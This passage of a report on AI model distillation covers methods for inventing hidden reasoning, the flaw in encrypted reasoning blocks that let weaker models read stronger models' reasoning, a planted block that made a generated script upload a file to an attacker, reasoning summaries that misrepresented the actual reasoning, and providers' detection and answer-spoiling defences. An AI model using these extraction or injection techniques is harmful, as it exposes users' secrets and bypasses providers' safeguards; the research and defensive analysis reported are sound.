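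Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. With the small student as surrogate, the invented traces averaged 81% of the length of R1's and shared about half their words with them. A Qwen model scored 28.3% on JEEBench before training, 36.3% after training on the invented traces, and 43.7% after training on the real ones. The invented traces improved the score by about half as much as the real ones did.

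The next table shows their results against GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its reasoning. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
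| The small surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Invented traces (small surrogate) | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Invented traces (R1 as surrogate) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Invented traces (R1 as surrogate, no summaries) | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |

Training the student models directly on the visible output made them worse, probably because they learned to skip steps they still needed. Adding summaries made the Qwen model almost useless. At least in this experiment, hiding the reasoning defeated the most obvious form of copying, but Trace Inversion gets around that protection.

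The gains look smaller against the right baselines, though. Zhang and colleagues highlight that Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with invented traces and 19.7% with the small surrogate's own. But the untrained model scored 28.3%, so the improvement is 3.3 points. With R1 as the surrogate, the improvement is much larger, but an attacker could have got almost all of it by training on R1's own traces, without querying GPT-5.4 mini. Those traces gave Qwen the same JEEBench score as the invented ones and gave Llama better scores on both tests. The researchers acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini and expect the method to be more useful when the target is much stronger than any available surrogate, but they didn't test such a case. On the programming test, none of the invented traces improved either student.

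Qwen did better with more queries, reaching 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench with 15,000. GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.4% and 85.1%, so Qwen had closed nearly half of the gap on the first test and a little over a quarter on the second. Some of that gain came from R1.

### Can invented reasoning teach better than the original?

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) reported better results without any summaries. The team collected answers and real traces from four open models. For each answer, they had other models, and sometimes the same one, invent alternative traces afterwards. They then trained a reconstruction model to prefer the real trace to the invented ones. It can write reasoning for answers from a model whose outputs it wasn't trained on.

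The reconstructions were tested on a raw Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using 5,000 of DeepSeek's answers. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH500.

| Reasoning the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek's real traces | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Reconstructions by Shen and colleagues | 57.9 | 33.2 |
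| Trace Inversion, re-run without summaries | 28.5 | 17.0 |

The reconstructions also worked better than reasoning written by another strong model. When the answers came from GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model, the reconstructions raised the student's scores by 8.9 and 6.4 points over training on the answers alone.

Part of these gains probably comes from learning how to respond to a test. The untrained student scored 0.2% on a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. On GPQA, a harder four-option test, its score rose from 3.5% to 19.2%, still worse than guessing. The maths results are more convincing because the student can't guess those answers, but they come from a single run with a very small student.

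Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, also found that training on invented traces could work better than training on the teacher's own. Wang trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of the student's model family, then used it to write reasoning for answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A student with nine billion weights trained on this reasoning scored 68.3% and 59.5% on two programming tests, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% after training on Fable 5's own reasoning. Trace Inversion again did badly, scoring 3.7% and 6.6%, though on answers from a different teacher.

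Wang's comparison is weak evidence. Each result comes from one training run. Halfway through training, the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on the first test before it recovered, so a lead of four points could easily be chance. Anthropic normally shows users at most a summary of a model's reasoning, so the public dataset Wang used may not have contained Fable 5's full reasoning. Wang also advertises a service that supplies the invented traces.

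The result is still plausible. Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1's real traces often follow dead ends, while an inversion model that is given the answer writes a direct derivation. Wang suspects that student models learn more easily from a familiar style. Under either explanation, the attacker doesn't need the teacher's actual reasoning. But Trace Inversion did poorly in both later studies, which suggests that the details of the method matter a great deal and that an attacker may have to try several methods before one works.

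### How much does hiding the reasoning cost the copier?

A teacher's exact reasoning can help a student model that gets no other training. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to operate websites by copying a stronger model. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks after training with the teacher's visible reasoning and 33.6% without it. Cutting each piece of reasoning off after 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, worse than leaving the reasoning out, possibly because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. Summaries are less harmful when they are coherent. They helped in *CoT-Proxy*, where shuffling them among the steps showed that the benefit came from their content.

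OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes training copies of the same pretrained student model on two kinds of material. Some copies learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning, and others from what customers can normally see, namely the final answers, reasoning summaries and exchanges with tools. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* says the tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity.

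OKDiario reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. Both students were then trained further, using reinforcement learning according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After that, the student trained on the exact reasoning did better only when it could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the student trained only on summaries did better. Exact traces may teach a student to think at length, which would hurt its performance when it has to stop early.

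OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That is a fair conclusion for attackers who can afford to run the student for a long time on each task, such as a well-funded group. For other attackers, the study suggests that summaries and tool records are about as useful as the reasoning itself, or more so. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its protections matter, and neither news report gives the size of the differences.

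*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers have been testing defences too early, because they stop after distillation while a real attacker would go on to reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, data that anyone can get from current interfaces improved the student models' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. The initial imitation only has to make the student good enough to solve some problems by itself, and reinforcement learning can then provide much of the remaining improvement. This works best for tasks such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the result, and doesn't help much with skills that only a person can judge.

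### The price of a partial copy

Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for their 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini. At that rate, 1.2 million queries, one for each example in a large public collection of reasoning examples, would cost about $21,000, while recovering a trillion weights would cost at least $9 million. Training can also take little computing time. The s1 student took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

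These prices are for training small student models in narrow skills. Flagship models cost more per token, and long tasks with tools need far more tokens than a maths problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the number of outputs and the computing power available for training among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes. The base model matters at least as much, but a rival can download a good one for free.

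None of these experiments produced a student that matched a leading model across many subjects. They also don't show what a company could achieve with millions of answers and a base model a hundred times larger. The company's student would start with nearly as much knowledge as the teacher, and imitation has worked best in that situation.

### Whether the safeguards come along

A provider's safeguards include behaviours trained into the model, such as refusing to help with an attack, and separate software that checks requests and suspends accounts. The software stays on the provider's servers, so a copy trained on the model's answers doesn't include it. The copy can learn to refuse only if its training data contains refusals or something like them, and an attacker who asks for maths solutions or bug fixes collects very few.

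Shen and colleagues sent harmful requests to their maths student models and had a safety classifier judge the replies. Before training, the student replied safely to 7% of the requests. Training on the teachers' real reasoning raised this to between 16% and 22%, and training on the reconstructions raised it to between 9% and 16%. The students seem to have learned a little caution, but even the best of them replied unsafely to almost four in five requests.

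Unwanted refusals don't transfer easily either. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoids questions that are politically sensitive in China. Yu and colleagues compared its answers to 76 such questions with its answers to similar questions about other countries. Four AI judges rated how censored each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers to the sensitive questions averaged 45 points higher. Yu and colleagues then trained an American open model on DeepSeek's financial reasoning. Its gap was −1.4 points, not statistically different from the 0.4 points it had before this training.

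Both studies used training data that had little to do with the refusals they tested. A student also trained on the teacher's answers to harmful or political questions might well pick up more of its refusals. But someone who wants a model without safeguards can leave those questions out. This is why OpenAI is particularly concerned about cybersecurity. Its models help customers find and fix flaws in their own software, and a student trained on that permitted work may learn skills that are just as useful for breaking into software.

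## Why did encrypting hidden reasoning fail, and what repaired it?

Providers of closed models show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, so a rival who trains on the model's answers has to invent the reasoning behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sending customers the actual reasoning, encrypted so that only the provider could read it. In the summer of 2026, researchers found a way to read it without breaking the encryption.

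### Why customers carry reasoning they can't read

A program that uses a language model through an API often has to send the whole conversation again with every request. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug. The model reasons about the likely cause and requests a test. The developer's program runs the test, then sends back the conversation so far with the results. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why it requested the test.

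The provider gives the customer's program an encrypted block containing the reasoning. The program sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. This avoids the cost of storing the reasoning and works for customers who choose settings under which the provider retains no data. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that if the blocks work with several models, a customer can also switch models in the middle of a conversation without losing the reasoning.

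### What the encryption guaranteed

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks when he got an error message from Claude about an invalid "signature". He describes his experiments in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). The blocks grew when the model reasoned for longer, and changing any of the encrypted text caused an error. He concluded that the providers were using authenticated encryption.

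This method turns a message $m$ into a ciphertext $c$ and a short tag $t$, using a secret key $K$ and a fresh number $n$. The tag can also cover extra information $a$, such as the model's name, which stays readable but which nobody can change unnoticed. When a block comes back, the server calculates

$$\mathrm{Dec}_K(n, a, c, t) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } t \text{ matches } n, a \text{ and } c \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

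Without $K$, a customer can neither read the reasoning nor replace it with a forgery. But the tag shows only that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, so a copy also passes the check. To tie a block to one customer and one conversation, the provider has to include both in $a$ and compare them with each request. Panfilov and colleagues found it unclear why the providers hadn't done so.

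Encryption doesn't hide the length of a message. Green put a secret into a model's instructions and arranged for the model to reason for longer when a given bit of the secret was 1. The visible answer was always the same, but both the size of the encrypted reasoning block and the response time revealed the bit. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, because the leak comes from how much the model reasons.

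The guarantee also ends once the server decrypts the block. From then on, the reasoning stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it.

### Blocks that worked in any conversation

Green sent unaltered blocks to OpenAI and Anthropic in new sessions and from different accounts, and both services accepted them. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When Green inserted the block containing that reasoning into a new session on another account, the model produced the same number, although nothing else in the session mentioned it.

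But he couldn't reliably extract reasoning. If he had told the model to withhold something from the user, it mostly withheld it in the new session too. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

Panfilov and colleagues extracted hidden reasoning by giving encrypted blocks of it from a provider's strongest models to its cheaper ones. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, and they also check the output for it. The cheaper models had weaker protections but could read many of the same blocks. The researchers could therefore make Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 write out the reasoning of the much stronger Opus 4.8 without getting past the safeguards on Opus.

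The method worked at all three companies. In July 2026, every Gemini model in the study could read blocks from every other. The Claude models could also read each other's blocks, except Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier generations, though getting them to write out the contents took more effort.

At the prices of the time, writing out 10,000 long pieces of reasoning with Haiku would have cost about $720, plus the cost of the original answers unless the attacker used blocks that other people had published. The attacker would then have had the teacher's own reasoning instead of an invented substitute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the people behind a campaign to extract reasoning from the company's models did not break the company's encryption either.

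### How accurate was the recovered text?

Panfilov and colleagues had no original reasoning to compare with the text they recovered, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. They had the models solve 120 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, recovered the reasoning, and sent it to the original model as ordinary input to count its tokens. A complete copy of reasoning billed at 5,000 tokens should also contain about 5,000, while a summary would be much shorter. The two counts were close for most problems with every model tested.

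A matching length doesn't prove that the recovered text has the same wording as the original reasoning. The cheaper model could have rephrased a sentence, or left out one passage and made up another of similar length. The check also relies on the providers' token counts being exact. However, some recovered reasoning contained passwords and other details that appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. A model is unlikely to guess a working password, so at least parts of the text were probably genuine.

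The recovered reasoning sometimes contradicted the official summary. For one problem from the 2025 AIME, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution using triangles. In the recovered text, the model called it a known problem and gave the correct answer, 60, before calculating anything. Panfilov and colleagues report a considerable number of misleading summaries. This strengthens the objection in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

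### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' work, including encrypted blocks they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then searched the text for private information and flagged 1,028 blocks (0.3%). Because one record can contain many blocks, the share of records that leaked at least one item was higher, at 4.9% (328 records).

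In total the researchers found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tasks. Genuine users' sessions contained these items, among others:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| API keys | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |

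Of the 704 items recovered from the reasoning in genuine sessions, 64 were missing from the visible conversation. Some users may have deleted them before publishing, without knowing that the encrypted blocks still contained them. Asking an agent to remove secrets from the record could make matters worse, because the model would list those secrets in its hidden reasoning.

Blocks could also carry harmful instructions into other people's sessions. Customers can't forge a block, but they can get a model to reason about an instruction and then keep the block it returns. Panfilov and colleagues inserted such a block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and requested a script for editing a presentation. The script edited the presentation but also uploaded it to an attacker's server. A victim who continued a published session containing such a block could not have seen the instruction.

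### Tying a block to its conversation

The providers responded to the researchers' report, and by August 2026 the published attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues also proposed more lasting repairs. The most thorough is to keep the reasoning on the server and give the customer only a random reference number, but this requires storage and makes the service more complicated. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each answer, which would leave nothing to steal, but the model would have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

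OpenAI and Anthropic kept the blocks but restricted where they work. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a design in which the tag also covers a fingerprint of the conversation up to that point. The server recalculates the fingerprint from the conversation it receives, and the block fails the check if even one earlier word has changed.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two restrictions that began with Claude Fable 5.1. Earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, although it can read theirs. A block also becomes invalid if the customer changes the instructions, tools or messages that came before it. OpenAI introduced similar rules with GPT-6.2 in November. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning if the customer edits the earlier conversation, moves to a lower model version, or changes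 the end-user account or organisation.

The next table shows what restrictions on account, model and conversation can achieve together.

| What someone does with a block | Original design | With all three restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Alters it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Moves it to another conversation | Accepted | Rejected or ignored |
| Uses it from another account | Accepted | Rejected or ignored |
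| Gives it to a weaker model | Often accepted | Rejected or ignored |
| Continues the original conversation normally | Accepted | Accepted |
| Continues the original conversation and requests the hidden reasoning | Accepted | Accepted |

In the last case, the server can't reject the block because the customer is using it as intended. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue, so it can always repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore say that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden".

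Providers therefore also train their models to refuse such requests, and they use classifiers, programs that check requests for extraction attempts and responses for leaked reasoning. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's classifiers also examine the data a model sends to outside tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there without including it in the answer.

The restrictions inconvenience honest customers, because many programs update the date in the model's instructions or shorten old tool results to save money, and either change invalidates later blocks. Anthropic checks the earlier conversation by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. For older accounts, it checks only if the developer's request includes a particular setting. The check doesn't apply to the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 or to any model before Fable 5.1. Someone with an older account could therefore still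 move a Fable 5.1 block to another conversation, but not to a weaker model.

### How well the repairs work

OpenAI tested its repairs internally, using automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, says the results combine six attacker models. The table shows how often the attackers extracted reasoning.

| Source of the reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
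|---|---|---|
| An earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If these rates apply to single, independent attempts, an attacker who once needed about two attempts to get reasoning from an earlier request now needs about 500. For the current request, the number rises from four or five to about 110. The extra attempts cost the attacker more money and give OpenAI more chances to notice.

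Restrictions on moving blocks probably can't explain the improvement for the current request, because the model has just generated the reasoning and the attacker doesn't need to send any block back. Most of that improvement presumably comes from training and classifiers. For earlier requests, the test can't separate the effects because OpenAI changed the model and all the safeguards together.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the published attacks had stopped working, yet more than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning succeeded against its original safeguards. Blocking the attacks that researchers had reported was evidently not enough. The new figures likewise deserve some caution, because OpenAI designed both the attacks and the defences, and outsiders may think of methods that its automated attackers missed. OKDiario reports that the company is also adding some of the new protections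 to GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic said the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its platform fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after it introduced new classifiers, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

### How the blocks differed from DVDs

TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) argues that engineers had treated the encrypted reasoning blocks like copy-protected digital media, as if encryption only had to stop people from reading the contents. Film studios had also given customers encrypted discs and relied on the player to control how customers used them. In both cases, people got at the contents by exploiting the system meant to decrypt them.

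Anyone with a DVD key no longer needed the player or the studios' permission, but none of these attacks extracted the reasoning keys, which stayed on the providers' servers. An attacker therefore needed the provider's service for every block and lost access as soon as the service refused their requests.

The studios also had to keep old players working, whereas an AI provider can change its service for all customers at once. That change can protect blocks that developers published months earlier, but not reasoning that someone has already decoded.

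The repairs reached customers in stages. At the end of September, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI still had to bring the protections to versions of its models that other companies host. Anthropic's exception for older accounts resembles the studios' problem, since applying the check to everyone would break programs that customers already use. But Anthropic can end the exception whenever it decides the extra security is worth the disruption.

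## How much copying happens in practice, and how well do providers stop it?

AI companies rarely say that they have trained a model on a rival's answers, but Elon Musk did so in court, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that AI companies generally do this to one another. Outsiders learn about larger and more secretive efforts mostly from what the targeted companies choose to publish.

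In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it from proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

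DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. These grades can serve as the scores that reinforcement learning needs when no program can check the result. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

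The accusations grew over the year. In the table, Google's figure comes from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The June figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*. The September counts for Alibaba and DeepSeek come from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), and those for Moonshot come from Tom's Hardware.

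| Published in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Unnamed companies and researchers | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, nearly 25,000 accounts, 22 April to 5 June |
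| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, over 3,500 accounts, May to July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, 5,380 accounts |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, possibly others | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users |

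Anthropic's three September counts add up to about 163 million exchanges. Its June and September counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Oddly, the larger of the two involves far fewer accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts in the September count by the fixed prompt they all used to extract Claude's reasoning, and it may have identified those in the June count by other signs.

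According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges came from Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. This would make their chatbots look better even if they never trained on the answers. But Anthropic also says Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and later had Claude write it out, which suggests Moonshot wanted training data too.

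The campaign OpenAI reported was much smaller, and the company was less sure who was behind it. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts but couldn't tell whether they all belonged to one group. OpenAI counted attempts to extract hidden reasoning but did not say how many succeeded.

The American government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six are the four in the table plus StepFun and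 Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. If Anthropic describes these matches correctly, they are strong evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't inspect the logs.

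OpenAI provided even less evidence, and Johnson, in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), notes that it offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. In October the news site The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this. Similar outputs wouldn't prove it either, because AI-written text is common on the web and can end up in anyone's training data.

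The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its February account to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and a company that competes with cheaper models has a commercial reason to attribute their quality to copying. But Anthropic also had to admit that one group of accounts had used Claude on an enormous scale for three months, which reflects badly on its defences.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. It released K3 on 16 July, so the requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July can't have helped train that version, though the campaign had begun at a low volume on 1 July. According to the government advisory, though, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That was enough time for a final round of training on Fable 5's answers but not for building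 a large model from scratch.

Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that American officials raised the issue with them in July. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

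The advisory's dates are a problem too. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed:

| Model on the advisory's list | Release | Compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8 months earlier |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 month later |
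| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 4 months later |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 8 months later |

The claim could still be true of later versions. DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until the end of the year. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, when the collection supposedly ended. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone use them. These mistakes make the advisory a poor source for which model learned from which, though they don't refute the main accusation.

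Some evidence comes from Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in April 2025, according to Moise's *China copiază și la AI* (2026).

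These documents show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and sometimes say so openly. But the examples involve thousands of answers rather than millions, and they don't confirm the secret campaigns. Together with the providers' accounts, they are strong evidence that copying is common. The exact counts and how much the copying helped are much less certain.

### How much of the catching up can distillation explain?

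Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by a few months. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But the number of answers the companies collected doesn't show how much those answers improved their models.

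A rough calculation suggests that distillation could matter in the later stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 2% of the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen's developers used to train an earlier model from scratch, so it couldn't replace the first stage of training. But it is a huge amount for the later stage. The number of exchanges is almost 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its student models.

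This fits the accused companies' reported requests, which were mostly for reasoning, programming and tool use. Distillation may therefore explain much of how quickly open models gain these skills, but little of their general knowledge. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $6 million. The advisory reasonably objects that the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training leaves out the cost of such data.

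Sokhansanj is more sceptical about the effect of distillation. In Anthropic's February count, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it was one of China's strongest developers. Sokhansanj suggests that its copying may have been no more than what every AI company does. But the count covered only traffic to Claude that Anthropic had detected. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was 80 times its February figure.

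The length of a developer's lag doesn't show how much it copied. Copiers can't start until the teacher model is available, and then they need time to collect its answers and train on them, so a developer that depended entirely on distillation would always be at least weeks behind. But a skilled developer with fewer chips that read the same published research could also be a few months behind without copying anything.

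The providers' new restrictions offer a better test of how much distillation matters. If it matters a lot, the gap should widen for models trained after providers cut off most of the extraction. The result may still be hard to interpret, because copiers can switch to another provider and because the US government said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

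### Finding the copiers

A request for help with data analysis looks innocent on its own, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same narrow skill. It looks for accounts that share payment methods, send requests with coordinated timing or use similar wording. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

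Looking at many accounts together helps providers detect copying. On average, each account in Alibaba's alleged campaign sent about 470 requests a day, which a programmer with a busy AI agent might also do, but the shared prompt revealed the campaign. A more careful copier could vary the wording, and some already do. One laboratory tested Claude's defences with 12,000 requests that each used a different trick, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

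Rate limits cap how much each account can use, but they do little against someone who can open more accounts. CNN Chile reports that the proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts, using false identities and stolen payment methods. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, a copier would need 30,000 accounts to make three million requests a day, roughly the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, and one network had already run 20,000.

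Fast bans are more promising. At that peak, each of Alibaba's accounts would have made about 71 requests in two hours. If Anthropic had banned every account after two hours, collecting 151 million exchanges at the same pace would have taken about 2.1 million accounts instead of 3,500. The copier could send requests faster, but that would make the accounts easier to notice.

Detection is difficult partly because legitimate requests vastly outnumber extraction attempts. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of legitimate requests. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 990 extraction attempts and block about 10,000 legitimate requests. A provider therefore can't ban an account because of a single blocked request without other evidence.

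### Spoiling the answers

A provider can also try to make its answers less useful for training. It can withhold logprobs and reasoning, the most informative material, but the customer still gets the text. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed a systematic way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider takes a small model as a stand-in for the student and makes a second copy that is slightly worse at, say, maths. When the real model chooses its next token, it favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the normal one does. Training on a token makes a student find it more likely, so training on these tokens pushes the student towards the worse copy. The probability of token $v$ is proportional to

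$$\exp\left(\frac{z_v}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(v)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $z_v$ is the real model's logit, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, $\epsilon$ measures how far the worse copy's weights differ from the normal ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose the model would normally choose among three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the added terms are 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The new probabilities are 45%, 44% and 11%. A reader would hardly notice these shifts, but they can add up over thousands of tokens and many answers.

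The method also makes the provider's model worse, because the model picks its most probable tokens less often. Savani and colleagues found that stronger settings lowered the teacher's accuracy as well as the student's. A provider that can't tell copiers from customers has to give everyone the degraded answers. The real student may also differ from the stand-in, and a copier can discard wrong solutions if a program can check them. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation can recover much of the performance lost to such defences.

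According to the advisory, copiers also check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, and they switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Anthropic says that Zhipu, while developing its GLM-5.3 model, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, noticed that the safeguards were degrading its results, and moved to an older Claude model and another developer's model.

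Secret changes also upset honest customers. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against distillation and made them visible after developers protested. Two days after the release, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. Customers who pay for the best model want to know when they are getting something worse, but if the provider tells them, copiers also learn when to try something else.

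### Marking the answers

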